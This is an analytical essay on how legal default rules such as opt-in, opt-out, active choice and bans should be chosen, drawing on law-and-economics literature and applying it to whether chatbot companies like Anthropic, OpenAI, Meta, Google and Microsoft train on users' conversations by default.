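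The text alerts seem to work mainly by getting people to move money sooner. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that customers who received one resolved 71% more overdrafts during the daytime of the first day. In Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's terms, the alert reduced the information cost to almost nothing while the customer could still act.

But Grubb and colleagues estimate that customers could have avoided over half of their overdrafts by using cheaper money they already had, and that the alerts achieved less than half of that potential saving. In an earlier paper with the same title, Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues found that people who rarely paid charges could avoid as much as half of them, while heavy users still paid most of theirs.

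Banks lose fees when alerts work, so they had both a motive to get customers to opt out and the access to try. Yet very few customers did. A free text is easy to understand, and customers liked it. Adams, Grubb and colleagues found that even people who opted out supported the alerts. This fits Willis's account, in which firms with a motive and access do the most damage when people are confused or unsure. The trials are a weak test, though, because the banks were working with the regulator and had little reason to campaign against the alerts while it was watching.

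### Who designs the screen

The banks could weaken the overdraft default because they designed the forms and screens on which customers made the choice. Websites that want to track visitors have similar control. European law generally requires consent before a site can place tracking cookies, small files that let companies recognise a browser on later visits or on other sites. The default is no tracking, but the site designs the consent banner or pays another company to do so. It can make "accept" a single click and put refusal behind a second menu.

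Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar write that most users give up the protection of European privacy law without understanding what will happen to their data. They doubt that longer notices and extra signatures can fix this, because firms respond by making the protection easier to give up. They would rather ban obstacles, such as a hidden refusal button, that make a protection harder to keep without giving users useful information.

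A firm may be able to ignore a protective default without persuading anyone to leave it. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that its next browser would send websites a "do not track" request by default, companies that track users promptly said they would ignore it, and the default could not protect anyone without their cooperation. Willis predicted in 2013 that sites would easily get people to leave even a legally binding version, because they could offer perks to people who agreed to tracking or shut out those who refused.

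With Apple's tracking prompt, one company wants permission and another designs the request. Since 2021, developers who want to track iPhone users across other companies' apps and websites have had to ask first, using a prompt that Apple designs. They can add a sentence explaining why they want permission, but they cannot hide the button for refusing. Apple has its own interests, since it also sells advertising. Comparing acceptance rates for cookie banners and Apple's prompt would not by itself show how much the designer matters, because the two ask about different things and appear at different moments.

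When a firm gains from people staying, it uses the same control over the screen to keep them there. Willis notes that Facebook users once had to work through 50 buttons and 170 options to reject its preset privacy settings. An opt-out that a company sets for its own benefit, such as permission to train on chatbot conversations, is therefore likely to keep more people in place than an opt-in that a legislature imposes on the same company. A default's strength depends on whether the designer of the screen gains when people leave the default. Legislators can change that by limiting what the firm earns when someone leaves, as the cap on credit card fees did, or by giving someone else control of the screen.

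## How to choose the party who should have to act

Before a legislature caps what a firm can earn or takes over the design of a screen, it has to decide who should have to act. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) imagine two neighbours, one who likes noise and one who likes silence. The state must decide whether the first may make noise or the second may have quiet. If it doesn't, the stronger neighbour wins.

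If the two parties knew everything relevant and could bargain without spending time or money, they would reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them had to act by default. The rule would still determine which of them had to pay the other. But real bargaining takes time and knowledge, and often doesn't happen. A ChatGPT user can't negotiate with OpenAI over her question about a rash, so the default rule matters a great deal to her.

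### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi's best-known answer, from accident law, is to put the cost of a harm on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, usually called the cheapest cost avoider. That party then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes recommends mixing two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas. Each user could check every answer with a chemist, or the developer could correct the model once for everyone. The developer can clearly prevent the harm with less effort. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* gives a contrasting example, in which a stockbroking firm uses a general-purpose model and breaks securities law. The firm is probably better placed than the model's provider to have prevented the violation, because it knows its clients and the rules it works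 under, while the provider may not know that a broker is using the model.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) offers practical signs that a party can prevent a harm, including access to information such as safety test results, the ability to change the system's design or operation, and the technical and financial resources to prevent harm or repair it afterwards. Frontier developers will often best meet these criteria, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that they are the cheapest avoiders.

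A party's ability to prevent a harm cheaply is of little use if the party won't respond to the incentive to do so. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, therefore looks for the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider. He argues that for physical injuries this is the AI enterprise, because consumers have cognitive biases and don't adjust their behaviour as the theory requires. Similarly, a user could opt out of training in a minute, but a rule that relies on her doing so will fail if she never opens the settings menu.

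Logue's enterprise includes both manufacturers and the businesses that deploy their systems, and choosing between them is harder. A hospital may control how doctors use a diagnostic model while the developer controls what the model gets wrong. The law can divide responsibility between developers and deployers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes a Colorado law that does so in certain discrimination cases, according to their relative fault.

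The economist Mario Rizzo doubts that courts can identify the cheaper avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises his argument that technological change and the lack of an objective measure of social cost make the attempt an illusion. He prefers strict liability, under which whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Herbosch (2025) is more optimistic, finding in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits the traditional economic analysis.

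When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most easily get the right party to act, for example by paying it. A developer already has contracts with the businesses that use its model and can require them to take precautions. The victim of a chatbot-written fraud has no contract with the developer or those businesses. Rizzo's objection is therefore strongest when the choice is between two companies, and much weaker when it is between a company and a member of the public.

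### Penalty defaults

The party that could prevent a harm is often the only one that knows about it. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed using defaults to make such parties disclose information. A penalty default disfavors the better-informed party, which must reveal what it knows to avoid the default. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, describes a penalty default as filling a gap in a contract in a way that at least one party doesn't want.

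The usual example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft to the engineers who needed it to make a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused the owners their lost profits because they had not told the carrier what a delay would cost them. Under that rule, a mill owner who wants full protection has to tell the carrier about the potential loss, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

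In an AI version, suppose a hospital buys a model for reading X-rays, and the developer knows from its own tests that the model often misses fractures in children. The law could make the developer liable for every missed fracture unless the contract names the groups of patients for whom the model's accuracy is poor. To avoid this liability, the developer would have to tell the hospital that the model often misses children's fractures, and the hospital could then have a radiologist read their scans.

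This works only if the developer can't escape the rule without giving the hospital the information. If a general disclaimer is enough, the developer will use one and the hospital will learn nothing. The overdraft rule had this weakness, because a bank could escape it by getting a customer's signature, without telling her how often she overdrew.

The penalty also has to cover failures the developer didn't know about, because a developer that is liable only for known failures has a reason not to test. Making it liable for every failure it didn't disclose gives it a reason to look. Some failures may be impossible to find in advance, though, and for those the penalty only raises the price of the product.

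Boardman notes that scholars still argue over which existing rules, if any, are penalty defaults. *Hadley* might be the rule that most carriers and their customers would have chosen anyway, since most late parcels don't shut down a mill. Penalty defaults are more useful as an idea for designing new rules than for explaining old ones. They also help only the parties to the contract, because disclosure to the hospital doesn't help someone who never learns of it.

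### Counting the cost of a default

When neither side is hiding anything, the traditional advice in law and economics is simpler. As Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar explain, it favours a "majoritarian" default, the option most people would choose, because fewer people then have to spend effort leaving. But many people who would prefer to leave a default never do, and the cost of leaving them with the wrong result belongs in the calculation too:

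cost of a default = number who would prefer the other option × (share who stay anyway × loss from the wrong result + share who switch × cost of switching)

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1,000 users. If they thought about it, 700 would refuse to let the company train on their chats and 300 would agree. Of those who would prefer to switch from the default, 80% don't. Ending up with the wrong setting causes a user 5 units of dissatisfaction, and switching causes 1.

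Opt-out: 700 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) = 2,940

Opt-in: 300 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) = 1,260

Asking everyone: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000

Opt-in beats opt-out because fewer people start in the wrong place, and asking everyone is slightly better still. But the two kinds of mistake are unlikely to be equally bad. Someone whose chats go into a finished model can't get them out, while someone who wrongly stays out can agree next week. If wrongly refusing costs only 2, the opt-in costs

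300 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) = 540

and now beats asking everyone. It would be wasteful to interrupt 1,000 people in order to spare 240 of them a small loss.

The assumption that 80% of people stay in a default they dislike is also high compared with the evidence. In this model, that share equals the gap in take-up between opt-out and opt-in. Under opt-out 860 users end up in training and under opt-in 60 do, a gap of 80 percentage points. Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average gap of only about 27 points. If 27% stay and a wrong result counts as a loss of 5 either way, the total loss is 1,456 under opt-out and 624 under opt-in, so opt-in beats asking everyone even without the lower loss. With these losses, asking everyone is best only if more than about 58% of people would stay in a default they dislike.

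The formula also omits people who are misinformed or pressured by sellers into giving up a default they would have preferred to keep. In the overdraft case, such switches were the main problem.

### When to ask everyone

Carroll and colleagues measured the effect of requiring new employees to choose whether to join a pension plan. In November 1997, the firm they studied replaced its compulsory form with a telephone line that employees could call if they wanted to join. Three months after starting work, 69% of employees hired before the change were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired after it. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half.

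The deadline doesn't seem to have made people choose carelessly. They picked contribution rates similar to those that opt-in employees took up to 30 months to reach. The firm changed other features of the plan at the same time, but Carroll and colleagues think those changes made joining more attractive for the opt-in group. If so, the study underestimates the effect of having to choose.

To work out when asking is best, they modelled an employee who puts things off. Each period that she stays at the default she loses

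L = κ(s − d)²

where s is the saving rate that suits her, d is the default rate and κ is a constant that sets how much a mismatch matters. Changing the rate takes effort, which varies from period to period, so it can make sense to wait for a quiet day. But she also gives too much weight to today's effort compared with later losses, and so she waits too long. If she has a chance p of acting in any period, and acting costs her a on average when she does it, their equation for her total expected loss rearranges to

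total loss = a + L × (1 − p) ÷ p

As a result, a slightly wrong default can do more harm than a terrible one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she loses 1 a month from a mild mismatch, has a 10% chance of fixing it each month, and loses 1 more when she does. Her expected total loss is 1 + 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 10. With a default so bad that she fixes it on the first day, she might lose only 2, from the effort of dealing with it on an inconvenient day.

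Carroll and colleagues find that the best policy depends on how much people's preferences differ and how badly they procrastinate. If people want similar things and don't procrastinate much, the default should be in the middle of what they want. If they want very different things and don't procrastinate much, it should be towards one end, so that people who want something far from it opt out quickly and people who want something near it can take their time. If they procrastinate badly, it is best to make them choose. Permission to train on chats fits the last case quite well, since the harm is vague and delayed and a user can always deal with it later.

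Reminders may not be a substitute. When researchers surveyed 1,503 employees who had not joined their pension plan, 3.3% of the 123 who replied joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't reply. The first figure is only about four people, but the comparison gives no sign that thinking about the plan led employees to join. The British overdraft alerts probably did better because they told customers about a charge they could still avoid that day.

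Asking people is much less useful when they don't know the answer. Carroll and colleagues would ask employees how much to save, because workers' own idea of a good rate averaged 14% of pay, close to what many experts recommend. They would set a default for which funds to buy, because ordinary households choose funds badly. Similarly, a chatbot user can say whether she minds a company training on her messages, but she can't be expected to set the threshold at which a filter blocks requests about malware. In the first version of the example, asking everyone beat the opt-in by 260. That advantage would disappear if about 5% of the 1,000 users answered wrongly, at a loss of 5 each.

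### What counts as a loss

It is unclear why the 560 people who stay in the opt-out against their wishes don't switch, since each would lose 1 by switching and 5 by staying. They may be procrastinating, or they may never have noticed the setting. But switching may also be more trouble than the example assumes, they may mind staying less, or seeing the default may have changed what they want. The loss is real in only some of these cases.

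Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, used data from three companies' pension plans to test several explanations for why workers keep the default contribution rate. If effort were the only reason, the average worker would have to find changing the rate as bad as losing thousands of dollars, which is hard to believe. Anchoring, in which the default shifts a person's idea of the right rate towards itself, seemed to fit the data best.

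Anchoring makes it very difficult to say which default is best. Bernheim and colleagues considered raising the default contribution at one of the companies from 0 to 15% of pay, leaving aside any employer match. The change makes workers worse off by 2.35% of income if judged by the preferences they have when anchored at zero, but better off by 2.89% if judged by the preferences they have when anchored at the maximum. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that, across all the theories and ways of judging, "virtually any default contribution rate may be optimal".

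Their practical conclusions are less discouraging. If procrastination or inattention is the explanation, choosing the default that the fewest people leave is a reasonable rule of thumb, and without an employer match the loss from choosing the wrong default is small. They also found that the best design was either an attractive default with no penalty for staying in it, or a penalty so large that nearly everyone had to choose. Designs in between did badly. If that holds for chatbots too, repeatedly nagging users about a setting could be worse than either leaving them alone or asking them once and requiring an answer.

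A regulator can also get better data on what users want before it sets a default. It could require a company to ask a random sample of new users to choose, with no option preselected, and see what they pick. If nearly all of them refuse, the regulator should set an opt-in. If they split evenly and care a lot about the choice, it should require the company to ask everyone. The regulator should write the question, because the wording would influence the answers.

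### When a mandatory rule is better

So far the model includes only the effects on the person who chooses. Suppose each user whose chats go into training also causes a harm of 3 to other people, such as a sister whose divorce the user described. A ban on training on chats is then a fourth option. In the version of the example where wrongly refusing causes a loss of 2, the ban causes a total loss of 600, because the 300 people who would have agreed lose 2 each.

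| Rule | Users whose chats go into training | Cost to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 860 | 2,940 | 2,580 | 5,520 |
| Asking everyone | 300 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Opt-in | 60 | 540 | 180 | 720 |
| Ban | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The ban now leads to the smallest total loss. Each person who opts in gains 2, loses 1 to the effort of switching and does 3 of harm to other people. No default can fix this, because the person choosing doesn't bear the harm. With these numbers, the ban is better than the opt-in whenever the harm to others is greater than 1 per user, which is the net gain to each person who opts in.

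Economists usually suggest charging for the harm instead of banning the activity. Calabresi and Melamed consider a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours could in theory pay him not to, but there are too many of them, and each would hope the others paid. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the harm. But if the tax would be so high that nobody would pay it, calculating and collecting it is a waste, and the state should just forbid the sale. The example is such a case because nobody would pay 3 for a net gain of 1. Calabresi and Melamed also favour prohibition where the harm to outsiders is serious but nobody can put an acceptable price on it.

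Irreversible results cause a different problem, because much of the appeal of a default is that a person can change her mind later. Once a developer publishes the numbers that make up a model, for instance, anyone can copy them and the developer can't get them back. The developer may also be unable to pay for the damage. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer has only $10 billion to lose. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected loss is $10 million. It would not choose to spend $50 million on a test that removed the risk, although the test would be well worth the money to everyone else.

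Ramakrishnan (2026) reaches a similar view of frontier AI. He argues that liability after the event is inadequate by itself, and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure in advance that developers investigate and reduce those risks. Such a rule can ban release temporarily, until the developer has done certain tests that no one can waive. The burden of proof determines what should happen if the tests are inconclusive.

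Defaults are weakest when the person choosing profits from the harm. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write fraudulent emails unless the user changes a setting. Of 1,000 users, 990 are honest and never change it, while the other 10 are fraudsters who all do. The default stays on for 99% of users but stops none of the fraudsters. Under the cost formula, the fraudsters' profits would even count as a benefit of letting them switch.

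Companies are a less extreme case, but a protection they can opt out of is also a poor fit for them when it costs them money. A developer deciding whether to test a model has staff whose job is to notice such choices, and it may reach the market weeks earlier by skipping the test. The fact that individuals put off filling in pension forms is no reason to think the developer would keep a costly default.

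Something similar happens when the user chooses but a company profits and can apply pressure. If sales messages persuaded half of the 700 reluctant users to agree, those 350 would lose 1,750 in total. The messages might also reach people who wanted to agree and hadn't got round to it, but this could save at most 480. The lawmaker could first try to remove the company's gain or its control over the screen. If it can't do either, a rule that nobody can waive is probably better.

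### Objections to setting the rule for other people

The most common complaint is that defaults are paternalistic, because officials decide what is good for people and then rely on their inertia. Calabresi and Melamed partly answer this by arguing that the law has to start somewhere, so a society that mildly prefers one outcome can start there and let individuals buy or sell their way out, which is less coercive than a ban.

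But they also point out that a default that is very hard to leave has nearly the same effect as a ban. The complaint is therefore most serious when leaving is hard, and the remedy is to make it easy for people who know what they want. Asking everyone to choose intrudes less on their judgement. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is still a kind of paternalism, but it doesn't presuppose an answer.

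A ban that protects outsiders isn't paternalistic, since it restrains the user for someone else's sake. Other bans protect the person whose choice they limit, and Calabresi and Melamed separate these into two kinds. In the first, people agree in advance to a limit because they expect to be tempted, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The second kind rests on the assumption that someone else knows better, as when the law forbids minors to do things that adults may do. This kind needs much stronger justification when it applies to adults.

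Another objection, which is correct, is that mandatory rules block useful things. In the example, the 300 users who wanted a better chatbot and were happy to contribute lose out. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a law that stops sellers from disclaiming responsibility for defective products. It helps buyers who get injured, but all the others pay a higher price for protection they never use. Waiting can also do harm as irreversible as any accident. For example, a patient could die during a six-month testing period for a model that could have diagnosed their cancer early.

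So a lawmaker has to compare the two mistakes. With the numbers in the table, if the harm to others were 0.5 per user instead of 3, the ban would be worse than the opt-in by 30. If the harm is 3, the ban is better by 120. A lawmaker who thought the two figures equally likely should choose the ban, but one who gave the higher figure only a 10% chance should not. Making the rule narrow also helps. A ban on training on medical conversations blocks less than a ban on training on all chats, and a testing requirement that ends when the model passes blocks less than a prohibition.

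The last objection is that a majority's preference should not bind a minority. People can depart from a default, but the minority has to act to do so, and some of them won't manage it. Considering how much people lose, as well as how many prefer each option, removes part of the problem. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 users would refuse, but they include people seeking asylum or hiding from a violent partner, and they lose 20 on average if wrongly included. The other 700 lose only 2 each if wrongly left out. The total loss is then 4,860 under the opt-out, which the majority prefers, compared with 1,260 under the opt-in and 1,000 if everyone is asked.

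Some people will think that no total benefit, however large, justifies making the minority worse off. Bernheim and colleagues show that, under some technical assumptions, the only default pension contribution that meets this standard is zero, because it leaves no worker worse off than having no plan. Any higher default either takes money from someone who didn't want to contribute or makes her spend effort to stop it. The equivalent for chatbots is an opt-in, because a user who ignores it is where she would have been if the company had never asked for her data.

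## Conversations and posts used for training unless the user objects

The largest US chatbot developers chose an opt-out instead. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear to train on consumers' chats by default. By some estimates, these six companies hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

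The Stanford University researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to policies about the chatbot. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find documents that users see only there. This gave them 28 documents, which they labelled by hand using categories taken mainly from California's privacy law. A second team member reviewed each person's labels.

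Even researchers found it hard to piece the rules together. OpenAI's were spread across at least six documents, and King and colleagues think consumers may find the task practically impossible.

The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention training on chats. The team relied on a notice inside Amazon's chatbot, Nova, that the company may review and keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Policies describe only what a company may do, so they don't show how many conversations it has used for training.

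King and colleagues found no clear way for users to opt out of training at Amazon or Meta. Their text also reports none at Google, but their summary table lists one. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chats indefinitely. Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, though Google did so only if a teenager had opted in. The researchers recommend that lawmakers require an opt-in for training, and that developers filter personal information out of chats whatever the user has chosen.

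### What has changed since the study

Microsoft has expanded the Copilot data it may use for training. In May 2025, its policy ruled out training on the contents of files that users uploaded to the chatbot. A later privacy FAQ allows training on those files after Microsoft has removed identifying details. The opt-out also seems to have become weaker. In an older version of the FAQ, Microsoft promised that opting out would exclude past, present and future conversations. The newer version mentions only future ones, so opting out after a year may not exclude that year's chats.

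Europeans may also have lost an exemption. Microsoft ruled out training on consumer data from the European Economic Area "until further notice" in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*. The newer FAQ lists six countries where Microsoft doesn't train on user data, including Brazil and South Korea, but none in Europe. The omission suggests, but doesn't prove, that training there has begun or could begin soon.

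Users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, can object to training by turning off a setting called Keep Activity. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in August 2026, Google then doesn't train on their future chats unless they send feedback, and it stores those chats for 72 hours instead of the usual 18 months. But turning the setting off also disconnects Gemini from some other apps, including Google Workspace, so a person who uses Gemini to search her email has to give that up to keep her chats out of training.

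Google sets the opposite default for sound and video. It doesn't use audio, or the video and shared screens from Gemini's live conversations, to improve its services unless the user turns on a separate setting, but it uses the transcripts of those conversations while Keep Activity is on. If a man with Keep Activity on asks Gemini aloud about his divorce and hasn't turned on the second setting, Google may train on the transcript but not the audio.

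OpenAI kept its default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, confirms that opting out applies to new conversations. At that time, its video app, Sora, had its own control, which the ChatGPT switch didn't affect. To opt out of both at once, a user had to use a separate privacy portal.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, has adopted the same arrangement for its coding assistant, which is also called Copilot. On April 24, 2026, GitHub began training on what individual users type into the assistant and what they get back, including snippets of code, unless they opt out, as its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains.

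Refusing training doesn't stop every use of a chat. In Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, King describes a hypothetical user who asks for low-sugar recipes, gets classified as having a health problem, and starts to see adverts for medicines. A company can profile users this way without training a model. Microsoft's chatbot has separate switches for training and personalisation, and personalisation is on by default where it is available, so a user who wants neither has to opt out twice.

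### How Anthropic changed its default

Anthropic's switch to an opt-out for Claude is the best-documented change. The company announced it on August 28, 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). New users would choose a setting at signup, and existing users would see a pop-up.

A screenshot in The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* shows the pop-up that existing users saw. It had a large black "Accept" button and a smaller training toggle, already switched on, with a label that began "You can help". A faint "Not now" button let people put off the decision. The Decoder calls this a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

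Existing users first had until September 28 to decide, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reported on the day of the announcement. Anthropic then moved the deadline to October 8. (Wheeler says the terms took effect on September 25, but Anthropic's own log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists September 28 and then October 8.) After the deadline, users had to make a choice to keep using Claude.

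The pop-up was an opt-out because its toggle was already on, although Anthropic describes users as choosing to allow training. If neither answer had been preselected, the same pop-up and deadline would have required users to make an active choice, with one more click.

Anthropic said the data would make Claude better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It also expected its systems for detecting harmful content to become more accurate and flag fewer harmless conversations. All users get these benefits, including those who refuse, so a self-interested person has little reason to share her data even if she would like everyone to share theirs. This is a reason to encourage sharing, but it doesn't justify a design that treats people as having agreed when they haven't noticed the question.

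The new terms covered only new or resumed chats. If a user had discussed an illness with Claude in 2024, Anthropic could use that conversation for training only if she asked another question in it while the toggle was on.

The toggle also determines whether Anthropic's five-year or 30-day retention period applies. The five-year period covers data in its training systems, with identifying details removed. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* now describes the 30 days as the time it takes to erase a chat from storage after the user deletes it. If a user refuses training but never deletes her chats, Anthropic may therefore keep them for more than a month.

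Anthropic doesn't train on "incognito" chats even if the toggle is on. However, its *Is my data used for model training?* states that Anthropic may use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses, even if the toggle is off. Anthropic can keep flagged chats for two years and their safety scores for seven.

### Why organisations get the opposite default

Anthropic's new terms did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Education or other commercial services. GitHub likewise excluded its Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default, while consumers have to ask for it and may not be able to get it.

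Bargaining power explains the difference better than payment alone. ChatGPT Plus, Claude Max and GitHub's Copilot Pro+ all cost money, yet their users still have to opt out. A firm that buys 5,000 accounts can have a lawyer read the terms, and if the firm leaves, the developer loses 5,000 subscriptions at once. An individual subscriber can cancel only one, and may never learn that there was anything to object to.

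Organisations can also forbid their staff to use a product on consumer terms. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only under university-managed licences. Staff may not use a personal plan on that code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. If GitHub trained on business data by default, it would risk losing customers like the university.

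The law probably matters too. Anthropic's log describes the company as a "data processor" when it handles personal data for commercial customers. Under the GDPR, a processor acts on its customer's instructions, so it can't decide on its own to use the data for its own purposes. Microsoft doesn't train on Copilot chats inside Word or Excel even for people with Personal or Family subscriptions, who have no special bargaining power. It may have judged that people wouldn't accept training on a tool that works inside their own documents.

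The default that requires people to opt out applies to those least equipped to do so. A bank's legal department would find an opt-out clause in an afternoon, but a customer asking a chatbot about debts at home has to find it without that help.

### Meta and the European right to object

Under the European Union's GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. Training is opt-in if the company relies on consent and opt-out if it relies on legitimate interests. It can rely on legitimate interests only if people's rights don't outweigh its own interest. King and colleagues found that every developer in their sample that mentioned the GDPR claimed legitimate interests.

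How to judge Anthropic's pop-up depends on the legal basis for using the data. According to Wheeler, Anthropic's terms cite a "legitimate interest" in making sure that AI has a positive impact on society. On that basis, the toggle is a way to object, and the main legal question is whether Anthropic's interest outweighs its users' rights. The Decoder argues that the pop-up clearly fails European standards because a box ticked in advance doesn't count as valid consent, but this would be decisive only if Anthropic needed consent.

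Meta relied on legitimate interests on a much larger scale. It announced in 2024 that it would train its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, then paused after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns. *Training of Meta's AI Systems* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes the revised plan. From May 27, 2025, Meta would use adults' public posts and comments, past and future, along with what people typed into its AI tools.

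Meta made objecting easier than the GDPR requires by accepting objections without reasons. A user could fill in a form or make her posts private. But she had to object separately for each account, and the form covered only what she had published herself. If her brother had posted a photo of her with a caption about her pregnancy, she needed a different form, which Meta also offered to people with no account.

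The Irish commission, which supervises Meta on behalf of the whole EU, let the plan go ahead after Meta improved its notices, gave users more time and simplified the form. On May 23 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an emergency ban. The court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis, partly because users could keep their data out by objecting or by making their posts private. The ruling was preliminary, so it didn't settle the question for later cases.

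Under the court's reasoning, an easy opt-out helps justify not asking for consent, so companies have a good reason to make objecting easy. But this justification depends on users knowing they can object.

### What Meta's users knew and wanted

The privacy group noyb (2025) paid the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany about Meta's plan to train AI on their data. The survey found that 27% had not heard of the plan and only 7% wanted Meta to use their data this way, including 10% of men and 4% of women.

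Most of those who knew about the plan may not have learned of it from Meta. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta telling them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Some people will have seen a notice and forgotten it, so these figures understate how many people Meta reached. But someone who has forgotten a notice is not much more likely to act on it than someone who never saw it.

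noyb campaigns against Meta's practice and was considering a class action when it published the survey. It calculated that damages of €500 for each of Meta's 274 million EU users would come to about €137 billion. Some of its other arithmetic is loose. It estimated that 68.5 million people in the EU had never heard of the plan, which is 25% of 274 million, whereas 27% would be 74 million. Both numbers also assume that other Europeans were as well informed as Germans, and press coverage may have differed a lot between countries.

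When noyb threatened to sue in May 2025, Meta said the group's legal arguments were wrong on the facts and the law, and that it had given EU users a clear way to object.

The 7% figure doesn't mean that the other 93% would refuse. Some may not care either way, and people often agree to things they wouldn't say they want. Still, an opt-out matches what most people prefer only if nearly half of that 93% would accept it.

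The survey covers what people knew and wanted, not how many filled in the form, but people who hadn't heard of the plan can hardly have objected to it. If they were as unlikely as everyone else to want their data used for training, about 25% of users (0.27 × 0.93) neither knew about the plan nor wanted it. An easier form would not have helped them. Only an opt-in, or a question they had to answer, would have protected them without requiring them to learn about the plan first.

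### The proposal to write AI training into EU law

Companies that rely on legitimate interests still risk a court rejecting their reasoning. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reduce that risk by adding an Article 88c to the GDPR. The article would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI systems, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

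Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the EU member states' draft of April 15, 2026 explicitly opposed the new article. But according to Agence Europe, the EU's data protection bodies had supported the idea in February, on the condition that lawmakers add safeguards. By June, supporters were treating the new article as lost, for example in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

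By October the governments had changed their minds, and the negotiating position that Cornelißen describes would allow such training after all.

If the change becomes law, users will probably notice little difference. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that Article 88c would clarify the law but not transform it. Meta and Google already rely on legitimate interests and train on the data of users who don't object. The change would mainly affect lawsuits, because opponents would find it harder to argue that AI training can never be a legitimate interest. They could still argue that a particular company had ignored the conditions or made objecting too difficult.

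Sensitive data is a harder problem. The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing information about health, religion or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions that don't include legitimate interest. But people often tell chatbots about their illnesses, and a developer can't easily pick out every such message. The Commission therefore also proposed an exception for sensitive data that is incidentally included in AI training, which Truth on the Market supported. This exception could matter more to users than Article 88c, because it would weaken a prohibition that now protects them without any action on their part.

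### Why a late objection doesn't change the model

A company can delete a stored chat because it knows where the chat is, but a model trained on that chat doesn't store it in any one place. Each training example slightly changes a very large number of the values inside the model, and later examples change the same values again. King and colleagues consider it practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data.

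Suppose a woman tells a chatbot in January about her miscarriage. In March, the developer starts a training run that includes the conversation. She opts out in April, and the new model comes out in July. Her objection does not affect that model. She would have had to object before March, but companies don't usually announce when a training run will start.

A user who objects in April may still keep her January chats out of later training, depending on the company. Anthropic promises not to use her earlier chats in any future training run once the setting is off, so she loses control only of what it has already used. OpenAI and Microsoft promise only to leave out new conversations, so anything she wrote before opting out could still go into next year's model.

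Goodwin slightly overstates the problem in writing that an AI model cannot "unlearn" what it has learned, as does ZTFR in calling the right to object largely theoretical once the data is in a model. A developer could retrain the model without the data, but it won't pay to do that for one person. A regulator can also order a company to delete a model. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete the personal data they misused and the algorithms they built with it, though it had not done this to any large chatbot developer.

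The risk to any one person from a single chat is probably small. Most conversations leave no trace that anyone could recover, and some developers remove names and addresses first. But models sometimes memorise personal details and repeat them, and researchers have repeatedly got around the safeguards against this. The person who told the chatbot about her miscarriage cannot check whether her conversation is one of the rare cases.

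### One browser signal instead of many settings

Someone who uses ten online services may have to find ten settings, and check them again whenever a company changes its terms. California has reduced this burden for a related choice. Its privacy law gives residents a right to stop companies from selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. Instead of objecting to each company separately, a resident can turn on a signal called Global Privacy Control, which her browser then sends to every site she visits.

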